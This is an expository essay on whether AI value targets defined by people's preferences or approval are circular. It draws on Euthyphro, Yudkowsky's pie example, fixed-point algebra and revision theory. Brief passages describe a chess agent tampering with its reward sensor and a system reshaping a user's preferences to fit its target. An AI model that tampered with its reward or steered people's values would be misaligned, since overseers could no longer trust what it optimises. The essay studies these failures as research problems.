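# Value-learning targets defined by other agents' preferences

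## What it means to define a value by other agents' reactions

In value learning, an AI system learns what to pursue by observing how other agents, usually people, respond, without being given a list of values. It observes which options people choose, how they rate its answers, or whether they approve of what it did, then ranks options based on these observations and acts on the ranking. The *value target* is what the designers intend the system to come to value, as distinct from the data it learns from. A *reaction* is any response by another agent that the target refers to, such as a preference, a choice, approval, a rating, or an act of recognition.

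Some targets tell a system only to value whatever certain people prefer, approve of or recognise, which leaves the choice of values to those people. If they also value what others approve of, or if the system influences what they approve of, the target may specify no values, allow several conflicting sets of values, or specify values that the system itself instilled.

The case for learning values at all is that writing them down goes badly. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, discusses a 2001 suggestion by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard: train a program to recognise happiness in faces, voices and posture, then build a powerful system that brings about as much of it as the program can detect. Soares points out that the system would do best by manufacturing vast numbers of cheap animatronic dolls that set off the recogniser. His alternative borrows from image recognition. Nobody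 can write out by hand a rule for spotting a cat in a video, yet programmers can train a recogniser on labelled examples, and one might do the same with good and bad outcomes. (The dolls can come back, he warns, if nobody thinks to include a doll among the bad examples.)

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) formalizes the idea. A true utility function scores every state of the world, and the agent, which does not know the function, must learn it from observations and bring about states that score well. In practice, the observations are mostly choices and comparisons. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) explains that researchers usually assume people choose somewhat at random but pick better options more often, which lets a program infer people's preferences from their choices. This whole approach assumes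 that there is a true utility function to learn.

### Thermometers and votes

A thermometer reading is evidence of a room's temperature. The room would be just as warm without the thermometer, and a faulty thermometer can give the wrong temperature. In an election between Jones and Smith, getting more votes is what winning consists in, rather than evidence of having won. The voters may choose badly, but their votes can't be wrong about who won.

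A system can treat people's approval of an act as evidence that the act is good by some other standard, or it can define a good act as one that people approve of. A target of the second kind, "value what these agents favour" with no further standard, is a *reaction-defined target*.

The distinction is at least as old as Plato's *Euthyphro*. Socrates and Euthyphro agree that the gods love all pious acts and only those, but Socrates thinks the gods love them because they are pious, while Euthyphro thinks they are pious because the gods love them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities* describes how the philosopher Crispin Wright extends the dispute to other qualities. A square table is square however it looks to anyone, whereas a red apple, on one common view, is red because of how it looks to people with normal sight in decent light. Such disputes are awkward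 because both parties agree about every case, so no one can tell from a list of the things people approve of whether their approval tracks value or constitutes it.

*Procedural justice* (2015), an entry in *The Cambridge Rawls Lexicon*, explains a similar distinction between procedures drawn by the political philosopher John Rawls. A criminal trial aims to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and it can fail to do so. A fair lottery has no correct result independent of the draw, so whoever wins does so justly because the draw was fair.

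Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, asks what standing annotators' judgments have in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where annotators compare a model's outputs and training pushes the model towards the kind they favour. Annotators may be giving evidence about something, such as whether an answer is harmful. They may have the authority to decide how the system should behave. Or they may merely be standing in for designers who lack the time to judge every case. A developer who wants evidence should look for expertise and worry when annotators disagree, while a developer who wants annotators to decide should look for a representative sample and treat disagreement as normal. Coyne finds that developers seldom make clear which role their annotators have. OpenAI's 2022 instruction to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" left annotators to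 guess whether to apply company policy, community standards or their own.

An annotator who reports that most people would find a joke offensive is estimating other people's reactions. The report is evidence and can be wrong, but it is evidence of something like a vote. So a system can treat all its data as evidence and still have a target defined by reactions, and the circularity question concerns that target.

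Suppose ten people each rate a film by guessing how the other nine will rate it. If the film has some merit apart from its ratings, these ratings are poor evidence of it, and the solution is to find better evidence. But if the film's merit is defined as its rating by these ten people, there is no separate merit for better evidence to reveal.

### How evidence turns into definition

A procedure can go from gathering evidence about its target to defining that target without any change in its rules. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child deciding between banking and medicine. The child will ask one parent and adopt the answer as what to value. Banking is the easier career to do well in and brings a reward of 10, compared with 1 for medicine.

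If the parents agree on a career but the child does not know which, asking either parent reveals an answer that already existed. If the child instead knows in advance that the mother will answer "banker" and the father "doctor", the rule is the same, but the child chooses a career by choosing whom to ask, and a child seeking reward will ask the mother. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that this is not really a learning process.

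They also describe a subtler case in which the child has no idea what either parent thinks, and every combination of answers is equally likely. The odds of becoming a banker are then the same whichever parent the child asks, so the child cannot shift them by choosing whom to ask. Even so, if the parents happen to disagree, their answers cannot both report one fact about the right career, and the parent the child asks decides the matter.

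Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process *uninfluenceable* when the environment alone determines what the agent should value. This condition prevents the agent from steering what it learns to value, but it still allows targets defined by other agents' reactions, since the votes of people the agent cannot influence are also part of the environment.

A designer who intends the evidence reading can still end up with the other one. Everitt and Hutter consider a chess-playing agent that gets reward for winning and is clever enough to tamper with the sensor that delivers the reward. They define an agent that uses reward to learn the true utility function, and prove that without further constraints it scores its actions exactly as a plain reward-maximiser does, so it too gains by tampering. The underlying reason, according to *Embedded Agency* (2019), is that seizing the reward signal earns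 more reward than working out what the person giving it wants. Everitt and Hutter propose forbidding any action after which the agent would expect rewards that do not match its beliefs about the true utility function. The designer has to supply the starting beliefs, and their paper leaves open how to do that robustly.

### What it takes to fix the content

The *content* of a target is its ranking of options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on definitions gives the classical test for defining a name, which is that one must be able to prove that exactly one thing fits the definition. "The largest whole number" fails because nothing fits, and "the even number" fails because more than one thing does. A value target should pass the same test, and because a system will act on the target, the system must not be able to choose which content fits.

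Passing is no guarantee of quality. "Value whatever Caligula wanted" may have perfectly definite content.

One can test a reaction-defined target by guessing how much everyone values each option, applying the definition to that guess, and comparing the resulting values with the guess. If they match, the guess is a *fixed point*. Such a target can fail in four ways.

- No assignment of values satisfies the definition. Ann wants exactly what Ben does not want and Ben wants exactly what Ann wants, so Ann can neither want the window seat nor fail to want it.
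- Only total indifference satisfies it. Two friends each care about a film exactly half as much as the other does, so neither can care about it at all.
- Many assignments satisfy it. Everyone in an office wants to dress as the others want to dress, which fits suits all round and fits jeans all round.
- Exactly one satisfies it, but the system can move it. A music service has the target of valuing whatever its one listener likes, and a month of nothing but jazz turns the listener into a jazz lover.

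Indifference passes the classical test because there is exactly one answer. It still belongs on the list because the answer is that nothing matters, which gives a system no reason to choose one action over another.

A similar failure arises in the philosophy of colour if a thing's colour is defined as the colour it would look in good light. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a red chameleon sitting on a green carpet in a dark room. The chameleon turns green when someone switches on the light, so creating the conditions for judging its colour changes that colour. Asking people what they want can likewise change what they want.

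A single definition can settle some cases and fail on others in different ways. The Stanford entry gives the example of a predicate, *G*, with these rules: Socrates is G; Plato is G if he is G; Aristotle is G if he is not; nobody else is. Socrates is G by stipulation. The definition is consistent with Plato being G or not G, but either assumption about Aristotle contradicts it. The *revision theory* of definitions handles such cases by starting from an arbitrary guess and applying the rules repeatedly. Socrates is G from the first step, Plato keeps whatever status the guess gave him, and Aristotle alternates forever between being G and not being G. A target defined by other agents' reactions could likewise give a definite answer about murder but not about neckties.

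Defenders of the revision theory count this partial guidance in favour of circular definitions, and the entry adds that ordinary words like "bald" have no sharp boundary either. That is a fair defence of a word, since a speaker can decline to say whether a man is bald. It helps a value target less, because a system that has to take one of two options will take one even where the target doesn't rank them, and its choice will then depend on something else, perhaps an accident of training.

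### Anchors, and three things people call circular

An *anchor* is an input to a definition that does not depend on anyone's reactions to the thing being defined. Its counterpart in logic is the base clause of a recursive definition. For example, a number's cube can be defined as its square times the number, its square as its first power times the number, and so on down to its zeroth power, which is defined as one. The notion of a power appears on both sides of this definition, but the Stanford entry regards the circularity as only apparent, because the definition is provably equivalent to one without it. For people's preferences, the natural anchor is whatever each person wants regardless of what anyone else wants.

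Anchors are not always enough, since the clause about Socrates doesn't settle Plato's case. They are also not strictly necessary, as another of the entry's examples shows, adapted here from numbers to people. Only Ann and Ben are candidates for a guest list. Ann is on it exactly when at least one of them is, and Ben is on it exactly when neither is. There is no base clause, yet the only list that obeys both rules includes Ann and excludes Ben. Without an anchor, though, a designer relies entirely on the structure of the rules to determine the result.

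The word "circular" covers several situations. A circular *definition* uses the term it defines and cannot do without it, as when "good" means "what people consider good". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Definitions* also count systems of interdependent definitions as circular. For example, if Ann's target is whatever Ben favours and Ben's is whatever Ann favours, the definitions are circular even though neither target mentions itself.

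An *explanation* is circular when its reasons lead back to what they are meant to explain. For example, someone might say that keeping promises is right because we approve of it, and that we approve of it because it is right. Even if it is clear what "right" means and which acts are right, neither claim has a reason independent of the other.

Mutual dependence doesn't have to involve either fault. A shopkeeper accepts a banknote because she expects others to accept it, and they accept it for the same reason. "Accept" has an ordinary meaning here, handing over goods in exchange for paper, and past trade explains people's expectations, so the explanation isn't circular. Two people can also each want partly what the other wants and partly something of their own, and still have definite preferences. Anyone who objects that a target is circular therefore needs to say which fault it has.

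### Where alignment meets the question

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human intentions or values, and recent papers complain that the field has not settled which. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) collects definitions that refer to human values, the designers' intentions, or the norms of a user community. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026), a survey, reports that researchers often leave the normative concept unspecified or conflate it with the behaviour they want from the system. According to *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), researchers also rarely distinguish explicitly between values and preferences. The complaint is usually about vagueness, but the vagueness also obscures whether people's reactions reveal a value or determine what it is. A developer who aims at "the norms of the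 user community", for example, has yet to decide which role the community's reactions play.

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, argues that alignment is not well defined because people disagree about values, their behaviour is incomplete evidence of what they want, and AI systems may change the values people use to judge them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) formalizes the last point by modelling what people want as something a system's actions can alter. The first two points don't seem to support Großmann's conclusion, since each person's values can be definite even if people disagree and those values are hard to discover. Influence is the more serious problem because it can make a target fail even when everyone's wants are clear.

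Several of the proposed remedies amount to anchors. *Position* (2026) rejects aggregated human preferences as a target. It proposes that AI pursue competence within limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, with people's preferences deciding only surface conventions and legitimate trade-offs. Accuracy is an anchor in the strict sense. Lawfulness is a mixed case, since laws result from votes, though mostly votes about other things. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) calls for designers to take a stance on what counts as a value, so that social pressure is not mistaken for one.

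Other proposals still define values by agents' reactions but improve the procedure. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would align each system with norms for its role that everyone with a stake has negotiated and agreed on. In a 2025 paper that Großmann discusses, Gabriel and Keeling propose principles that come out of a fair process. Großmann answers that this replaces the problem of finding the right values with the problem of defining a fair process, and if "fair" means only "what everyone thinks is fair", the definition becomes circular again.

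## Three people and a pie: fairness as what everyone thinks fair

"Fair is what everyone thinks is fair" is about the simplest way to define a value by people's reactions. Yudkowsky (2012) argues against this definition in *By Which It May Be Judged*, using a small example. Three people come across a pie in unclaimed territory at the same moment, and none of them made it or did anything to earn it. Zaire wants the whole pie. Yancy thinks a third each is fair. Xannon thinks a fair division takes everyone's ideas about what is fair into equal account.

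Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, sides with Yancy. He had already used the three characters in a 2008 dialogue, *The Bedrock of Fairness*, where Zaire is hungry and claims half the pie. He explained in the comments that he was answering people who respond to plans for a "friendly" AI by asking who it will be friendly to and who decides what "friendly" means. Xannon would settle such questions by consulting everybody.

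### Fzeem

Yudkowsky objects that defining fairness as what everyone thinks is fair is like announcing "Fzeem is what everyone thinks is fzeem". Someone hearing that for the first time learns nothing about fzeem. He argues that defining the counting numbers as whatever anyone thinks is a number would be no better. That definition only seems to make sense because people already have 0, 1, 2 and so on in mind, just as Xannon's listeners had a notion of fairness before he spoke.

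Yudkowsky thinks the word "fair" needs something like axioms. When mathematicians lay down that no two numbers have the same successor, they are identifying what they want to discuss, not giving orders. Someone with only a rough picture of the numbers also has the axioms, in the sense that you could draw them out by asking questions.

Yudkowsky gives no list of axioms for fairness, but a short list is enough for the pie: the three people share out the whole pie, people with equal claims get equal shares, and these three have equal claims. Only a division into thirds satisfies these axioms. Without the first, giving everyone nothing would be just as fair, because the shares would still be equal. The axioms would then fail the classical test for a definition, which requires that only one division fit.

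Axioms also help distinguish between kinds of disagreement. Yudkowsky imagines a pie big enough to save only one of three starving people. Someone who still insists on equal slices may have reasoned badly from axioms that call for drawing lots. Others get a fact wrong, such as thinking there are two pies. Still others use "fair" to mean something else altogether, so they don't disagree with Yancy about fairness but want something different. In the 2008 version, Zaire is hungry and could accept every general principle on the short list while arguing that his hunger gives him a larger claim, whereas in the 2012 version he offers no argument.

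Zaire could have his own axioms, such as "Zaire gets the pie", which is consistent and definite. Yudkowsky grants this, and says he cares about the thing he means by "fair", not about who owns the word. So axioms give the word definite content, but they don't show that anyone ought to care about that content.

In *LessWrong on morality and logic* (2013), the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci agrees with Yudkowsky about the pie but disagrees that moral judgment is "logic all the way down". Logic has to start from assumptions, and he argues that in ethics these come from human nature, because morality only makes sense for social animals with certain needs. Either logic or the needs of social animals would give fairness a standard that doesn't depend on what anyone thinks of this particular division.

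Pigliucci also responds to Wei Dai, who had replied to Yudkowsky that mathematicians can check a proof, whereas people keep overturning one moral argument with another. Pigliucci answers that people also deny climate change, and that this is no reason to doubt it. The comparison seems weak, because climate scientists have agreed ways to test a disputed claim, and Dai's complaint is that moral reasoning has no such test. If Dai is right, questioning people about fairness might never produce a settled list of axioms.

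### Euthyphro's two attempts

The older form of the problem also starts with disagreement among those whose opinion is supposed to decide. In Plato's dialogue, Euthyphro is prosecuting his own father for murder and is sure that the gods approve. Socrates asks whether one god might like what another hates. According to the introduction to Project Gutenberg's *Euthyphro*, the two then agree to amend the definition so that the pious is what all the gods love and the impious is what they all hate.

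Defining a fair division as one that everyone thinks fair doesn't help with the pie, because Zaire and Yancy disagree about what is fair, so no division meets the definition.

Socrates' deeper objection is that piety can't consist in being loved by the gods. An act is dear to the gods only because they love it, just as a parcel is carried only because someone carries it. But Euthyphro also agrees that the gods love pious acts *because they are pious*, so the piety must explain the love.

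The circularity depends on that last admission, which Euthyphro could have refused to make. He could have said that the gods love certain acts because they are kind, and that the gods' love then makes those acts pious. Similarly, legislators vote for a speed limit because it will save lives, and their votes make it law. This would be circular only if they voted for the limit because it was already the law. Yancy's reason for dividing the pie into thirds is presumably that nobody has a better claim than anyone else, and Zaire's reason for taking everything is that he wants it, so only Xannon's reason depends on what the others think fair.

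The problem with Euthyphro's way out, according to the introduction to an online edition of Plato's *Euthyphro*, is that if the gods love whatever they happen to choose, they have no reason for loving it. Yudkowsky builds on this worry. He argues that if God's command could not make it good to slaughter babies, no other change to the physical world could either, so what is right must be more like a fact of arithmetic. He compares this to the elegance of a proof. A surgeon could rewire someone's brain so that proofs with lots of vowels felt elegant to them, but those proofs would be no more elegant than before.

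If fairness is defined by people's opinions, altering someone's brain can change what is fair. Suppose someone slips Yancy a drug that makes her agree with Zaire. By Xannon's definition, it is now fair for Zaire to have the whole pie, but by Yudkowsky's it is still unfair. This objection is separate from circularity and applies to any definition by opinion, however precise. A person who thinks fairness is a convention, like which side of the road to drive on, can simply accept the result.

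### Doing the sum

Whether Xannon's definition is empty is a question that a little algebra can answer. Take "equal account" to mean a plain average of three views, one of which is Xannon's own. Call the share that Xannon thinks Zaire should get *x*. Zaire's figure is 1 and Yancy's is 1/3, so

*x* = (1 + 1/3 + *x*) / 3.

Multiplying out gives 3*x* = 4/3 + *x*, so Zaire's share, *x*, is 2/3. The same calculation for Yancy's share, with Zaire's figure as 0, gives 1/6, and Xannon's share is also 1/6. Although Xannon's view appears on both sides of the equation, only this division, the fixed point, satisfies it.

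If a second Xannon replaces Yancy, each Xannon averages Zaire's view with the views of both Xannons. The two Xannons compute the same average, so they must agree on the share *x* of the pie that Zaire should get. Zaire claims all of it, so *x* = (1 + 2*x*) / 3, which gives *x* = 1, and Zaire gets the whole pie.

The general rule is that the Xannons cancel out. However many there are, the fair division is the average of the views held by people who don't defer. A million Xannons and one Zaire give Zaire the pie, and a million Xannons and one Yancy divide it equally among the three who found it. The fixed views are anchors in the strict sense, and they do give the definition content. They also put all the power in the hands of whoever refuses to listen. (People whose wants depend partly on one another's wants obey similar equations.)

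Zaire can exploit this. If he claims half the pie, as he does in Yudkowsky's 2008 dialogue, and the rest is split evenly between the others, Xannon's average gives him 5/12. If he claims all of it, he gets 2/3. One reader of the dialogue noticed that Zaire need only wait for the other two to state their views and then demand the whole pie. The definition also doesn't specify who counts as "everyone". Another reader asked why Zaire shouldn't bring his dog and claim a share for it. If he instead brings a brother who wants no pie but agrees that Zaire should get all of it, Xannon's average gives Zaire 7/9.

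"Equal account" needn't mean an average, either. Suppose the three hold a vote, and Xannon, who wants to respect the general opinion, votes for whichever division wins. If he votes with Zaire, Zaire's division wins two to one. If he votes with Yancy, hers wins by the same margin. Both results satisfy the definition, which doesn't determine which one is fair. So the same three people can have one fair division or two, depending on how Xannon counts their opinions.

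With three Xannons, averaging fails too. They must all hold the same view, so the equation reduces to *x* = *x*. Any division satisfies it, whether equal thirds or the whole pie for the tallest Xannon. This is the fzeem case, and Yudkowsky's objection is right here.

### Averaging again and again

Perhaps the three Xannons could talk it over. Each starts with a hunch, hears the others, moves to the average and repeats. The statistician Morris DeGroot proposed this procedure in 1974 as a way for experts to reach agreement. Each person gives every member of the group, including themselves, a fixed weight, and these weights add up to one. In every round, each person's new opinion is the weighted average of the old ones. Zaire and Yancy each put all their weight on themselves, so they never move. A Xannon puts a third on each person present.

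The table shows the percentage of the pie that the Xannons would give Zaire after each round. Where there is no Zaire, it shows the share for the tallest Xannon.

| Group | Starting guess | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zaire, Yancy, one Xannon | 0 | 44 | 59 | 64 | 67 |
| Zaire, Yancy, one Xannon | 100 | 78 | 70 | 68 | 67 |
| Zaire, two Xannons | 0 and 0 | 33 | 56 | 70 | 100 |
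| Three Xannons | 0, 50 and 100 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Three Xannons | 0, 0 and 30 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

With Zaire and Yancy present, Xannon's starting guess doesn't affect where he ends up. The distance between his guess and two thirds shrinks by a factor of three each round, and after six rounds it is less than a thousandth of the pie. Three Xannons agree after one round on the average of their first guesses, so their result depends entirely on those guesses.

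A person who thinks that fairness is only what people think fair has no basis for a hunch before hearing someone else's. DeGroot's experts, by contrast, each start with some evidence about what they are estimating, such as the chance of rain. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare call DeGroot's model the simplest and best known of its kind, but add that it is typically not a rational way to learn, partly because people count the same evidence again each time it comes back to them from someone else. A large crowd can still reach an accurate estimate by averaging if no one person's opinion carries too much weight, but three Xannons have no fact beyond their own opinions to estimate.

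### The truth-teller

Logicians met the same pattern in sentences about truth. "This sentence is not true", the liar, is a contradiction whichever way one takes it. Its less famous relative, "This sentence is true", has the opposite trouble. Call it true and everything is consistent; call it false and everything is consistent too. The truth-teller, as logicians call it, is the three Xannons in a single sentence. (Replace "true" with "provable in arithmetic" and the puzzle disappears, because by a result called Löb's theorem such a sentence is provable.)

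In 1975 the philosopher Saul Kripke proposed a way to separate the good cases from the bad. He starts with no sentence counted as true or false, then settles those that don't mention truth, such as "Snow is white". He can then settle "'Snow is white' is true", then the sentence that calls that one true, and so on until no more sentences can be settled. Sentences that get a value this way are *grounded*. The truth-teller never gets one, because it would need to have a value already, and neither does the liar.

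Groundedness is too strict for the pie example, though it seems to be what Xannon's definition needs. Zaire's and Yancy's views can be filled in immediately, but Xannon's view is the average of all three views, including his own, which is still blank. If an average stays blank until all its inputs are filled in, Xannon never reaches a view, even though the algebra gives him exactly one.

The problem is that each figure is recorded only as "settled" or "blank". Even before Xannon has an opinion, the share he considers fair for Zaire must lie between none of the pie and all of it. Averaging each extreme with the other two people's figures, 1 and 1/3, narrows the range to between 4/9 and 7/9. Another round narrows it to between 16/27 and 19/27, and further rounds converge on 2/3 without a starting guess. With two Xannons and Zaire, the range converges on 1 in the same way. With three Xannons,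 it never narrows, so any share from none to all remains possible.

### Definitions as rules for revising guesses

The philosophers Anil Gupta and Nuel Belnap defend circular definitions more boldly. In *Truth and Circular Definitions*, a review of Gupta and Belnap's 1993 book, Orilia and Varzi say the book's basic thesis is that many central concepts are circular by nature. Gupta and Belnap's revision theory is the one that resolved the case of Socrates, Plato and Aristotle. Each row of the table applies it to the pie, using Xannon's definition as the rule for improving a guess.

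The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Revision Theory of Truth* (1995) has an example in which revision does better than Kripke's approach. Imagine three cards:

- Card A reads "Card B is true or card C is true."
- Card B reads "Card A is true."
- Card C reads "Card A is not true."

Whatever we guess about card A, one of B and C must be right, so A is true, which makes B true and C false. Every starting guess leads to this result within three steps. On most versions of Kripke's approach, none of the three cards gets a truth value, because each depends on another.

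Gupta studies rules like this in *Finite Circular Definitions*, including the one behind Ann and Ben's guest list. If the first guess is an empty list, applying the rule once adds Ben, applying it again replaces him with Ann, and after that the list stays the same. Gupta notes that a Kripke-style evaluation never settles whether Ann is on the list, even though every starting guess puts her there within two steps. So a circular definition can have content.

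Revision has its own limits. The liar sentence alternates forever, as Aristotle did. The truth-teller sentence keeps whatever value it starts with, as Plato did and as three Xannons keep the average of their hunches. We also can't always find out in advance which kind of rule we have. Gupta proves that no mechanical method can tell, for every circular definition of a property in the language of arithmetic, whether revision will start repeating within a fixed number of steps.

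Averaging is far more reliable. It settles on one answer, whatever views people start with, as long as each person who defers gives some weight, directly or through a chain of other people, to someone with a fixed view. For example, a Xannon who listens only to another Xannon who listens to Yancy will end up agreeing with Yancy. Anyone who knows who listens to whom can check whether the condition holds.

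### What is left of the objection

Suppose Zaire thinks the "fzeem" division gives him the whole pie, and Yancy thinks it gives each person a third. A stranger who adopts Xannon's definition can work out that the fzeem division is two thirds for Zaire and one sixth each for Yancy and Xannon, but still has no idea what "fzeem" means. It could mean the fairest division or the one that leaves the fewest crumbs.

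So a definition can rank the options without explaining its subject, and the algebra doesn't answer that part of Yudkowsky's objection. Xannon has to collect opinions *about fairness*, and to recognise them he needs some grasp of fairness that doesn't come from his definition. The Zaire of 2012 wants the whole pie, which isn't obviously an opinion about what is fair. Xannon's definition can't settle whether it is one, and a third of the pie depends on the answer. If Xannon counts it as an opinion about fairness, Zaire gets two thirds. If he treats it as just a desire, only Yancy has a fixed view, and Zaire gets one third.

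Xannon could avoid the decision by counting whatever people call "fair", whatever they mean by it. This rule isn't circular, since anyone can observe what people say. But if Zaire uses "fair" to mean "good for Zaire", Xannon is averaging answers to two different questions. A developer who averaged fairness ratings from people who understood the word differently would have the same problem.

Yudkowsky ran into a version of this when he argued with a reader, Paul Gowder, in the comments on his 2008 dialogue about how a superintelligent machine might settle moral questions. Gowder suggested an ideal process of reasoning. Yudkowsky pointed out that the same arguments might persuade people of different things if presented in a different order, and that the machine can't work out which order is rational until someone specifies how it should decide what is rational. "Bootstrapping is allowed, skyhooking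 isn't," he wrote. Gowder replied that if no procedure gives a justified answer, the best anyone can do is go by what people accept in the society that builds the machine, at the time they build it. That would give the machine something definite to work with, as first hunches do for three Xannons, but a society that built it a century earlier might have given it quite different values.

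## Two people choosing dinner, each wanting what the other wants

Xannon deferred to other people's opinions about fairness. People also defer to each other's wishes, and when two people do this at once, each may ask what the other wants to do and be told "whatever you want". *Taking into account another's preferences*, a forum post by the user GuySrinivasan, tries to work out the mathematics of that conversation.

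Suppose Rosa and Sam are choosing between burgers, Italian food and sandwiches at home. If each ignored what the other wanted, Rosa would score the options 3, 2.5 and 0, and Sam would score them 0, 2.5 and 3. These scores are their *own preferences*, the part of a person's preferences that doesn't come from concern for what other people prefer.

Each also wants the other to be satisfied. Call Rosa's overall value for a dinner *U* and Sam's *V*, and their own values *U*₁ and *V*₁. Then

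*U* = *U*₁ + *aV*

*V* = *V*₁ + *bU*

The weight *a* is how much a point of Sam's overall value is worth to Rosa, and *b* is how much a point of hers is worth to him. The post suggests first putting both sets of scores on a common scale, such as hours or dollars. Otherwise Sam could double his influence by doubling his numbers.

A system told to value whatever Rosa values needs to know *U*. But *U* depends on *V*, which depends on *U*.

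### Solving the equations

To break the circle, replace *V* in Rosa's equation with what Sam's equation says it equals:

*U* = *U*₁ + *a*(*V*₁ + *bU*) = *U*₁ + *aV*₁ + *abU*

Subtracting *abU* from both sides gives (1 − *ab*)*U* = *U*₁ + *aV*₁. As long as *ab* isn't 1, we can divide:

*U* = (*U*₁ + *aV*₁) / (1 − *ab*)

The same steps give *V* = (*V*₁ + *bU*₁) / (1 − *ab*). If each gives the other a weight of 0.5, the divisor is 0.75, and Rosa's overall value for Italian is (2.5 + 1.25) / 0.75 = 5.

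| Dinner | Rosa's own value | Sam's own value | Rosa's overall value | Sam's overall value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers | 3 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Italian | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 | 5 |
| Sandwiches | 0 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

Rosa and Sam both choose Italian, which was neither's first choice. Their preferences still differ. If the Italian restaurant is closed, Rosa wants burgers and Sam wants sandwiches.

We can reach the same numbers by adding up each round of concern. Rosa gets 2.5 from eating Italian food and 1.25 from Sam's enjoyment of it. She also enjoys his pleasure at her enjoyment, which adds 0.625, and so on. Her running total goes 2.5, 3.75, 4.375, 4.69 and approaches 5.

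The post's author was puzzled that Rosa's choice doesn't depend on *b*, the weight Sam gives her. In the comments, Richard Kennaway pointed out that *b* does affect the size of her overall values, through the divisor. It doesn't change their order because Sam's concern for Rosa only adds a multiple of her ranking to his. When she takes his wishes into account, that part just adds her own ranking to itself, which leaves the order the same.

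*Interdependent Altruistic Preference Models* (Simon, Saari and Keller, 2020) works through a similar example, where a couple chooses how spicy dinner should be on a scale from 0 to 1. The first person loves spice but gives 80% of the weight to the partner's overall value and 20% to their own taste. The partner likes mild food and gives equal weight to their own taste and the first person's overall value. Solving for both values together gives the first person a ranking based one third on their own taste and two thirds on the partner's. The partner's ranking is based five sixths on their own taste and one sixth on the first person's. Their ideal spice levels are about 0.06 and 0.01, compared with 1 and 0 if neither cared about the other.

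These figures assume that people add their concern for others to their own enjoyment. Simon and colleagues also try a version in which the partner's overall value is their own enjoyment *multiplied by* the first person's overall value, so the partner can't be happy if the first person is miserable. The range worth considering is then higher, from 0.13 to 0.25. As with Xannon's average and Xannon's vote, the result depends on how people take each other into account, as well as how much.

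### When the equations go wrong

If Rosa and Sam have no dinner preferences of their own and each gives the other's preferences a weight of 0.5, both are indifferent between all the options, like the two friends who each cared about a film half as much as the other did.

One commenter on the post suspected that real conversations like this happen either because neither person has a strong desire or because both are too inhibited to state one. In the first case, a system would find few preferences to learn, but in the second, Rosa and Sam have preferences of their own, and the system could look for better evidence of them.

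Polevoy, de Weerdt and Jonker (2018), in *Towards Decision Support in Reciprocation*, study a related process in which people repeatedly respond to how others treat them. Some agents always give weight to a fixed inner kindness, while others mix what they receive with their own last action. When two fixed agents meet, their behaviour settles at levels given by a formula with the same kind of divisor as Rosa and Sam's, one minus the product of their weights on each other. In groups that mix both kinds of agent, only the fixed agents' kindness affects the levels at which everyone settles. Rosa's and Sam's own preferences about dinner play the same role in their equations as this fixed kindness.

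The equations can fail if two people care about each other too much, even when each has clear preferences of their own. The next table shows Rosa's overall values when she and Sam put the same weight on each other.

| Weight on the other person | Burgers | Italian | Sandwiches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 151 | 250 | 149 |
| 1 | no solution | no solution | no solution |
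| 2 | −1 | −2.5 | −2 |

At a weight of 1, Rosa's value for burgers is 3 more than Sam's, and Sam's equals Rosa's, so her value would have to be 3 more than itself, which is impossible. If neither has preferences of their own, the equations reduce to *U* = *V*, and any two equal numbers satisfy them, just as any division did for three Xannons. Simon and colleagues rule out this case because it provides no information about the value either person achieves.

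When both weights are 2, there is exactly one solution, but it is absurd because Rosa and Sam both put Italian last, even though Italian scores highest when you add her own value to twice his. The divisor, 1 − *ab*, is now −3, which reverses the ranking. If Rosa came to like burgers more, her overall value for them would fall. Simon and colleagues mention the same case and note that in the only possible solutions, each person's overall value falls as their own enjoyment rises.

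So a definition can pass the classical test by having exactly one set of values that fits, and still get the values backwards. Rosa and Sam would also never reach the solution at a weight of 2 by thinking about each other. If they start with their own values and keep adding concern for the other's latest total, the numbers grow without limit, but Italian stays ahead at every step after the first. A commenter on *Taking into account another's preferences* made this point with a different example, arguing that a product of weights above 1 doesn't have to cause indecision.

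In *Affective interdependence and welfare*, Heifetz, Minelli and Polemarchakis (2023) propose a test that detects the problem. Suppose people slightly misjudge how satisfied the others are, then repeatedly reassess their own satisfaction in light of everyone else's. A solution is stable if this process brings them back to it. Heifetz and colleagues consider stability a plausible requirement, since without it the slightest misperception would drive people away from the solution.

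With weights of 0.5, Italian is worth 5 to both. If Rosa thinks it is worth 6 to Sam, her own value becomes 5.5, his becomes 5.25, and the error continues to halve at each step. With weights of 2, the solution is −2.5. If Rosa thinks Sam's value is −2.4, hers becomes −2.3, his becomes −2.1, and hers becomes −1.7. The error doubles at each step, so their values keep moving away from the solution.

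The ranking comes out in the correct order whenever *ab* is below 1, but stability for two people also requires *ab* to be above −1. The difference matters when one of them is spiteful. Say Rosa gives Sam a weight of 2 and he gives her −1. Her overall values are then 1 for burgers, 2.5 for Italian and 2 for sandwiches, which is the order you would expect from someone who cares more about Sam's taste than her own. But any error doubles and changes sign each time it passes from one to the other and back, so they would never settle on those values by reassessing.

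### More than two diners

For a larger group, we can write all the equations at once as *U* = *s* + *WU*. Here *U* lists everyone's overall value for one dinner, *s* lists their own values, and *W* is a table showing how much weight each person gives each of the others. Following the concern around the group gives

*U* = *s* + *Ws* + *W*²*s* + …

The first term is each person's own value. The second adds that of the people they care about, and the third adds that of the people those people care about.

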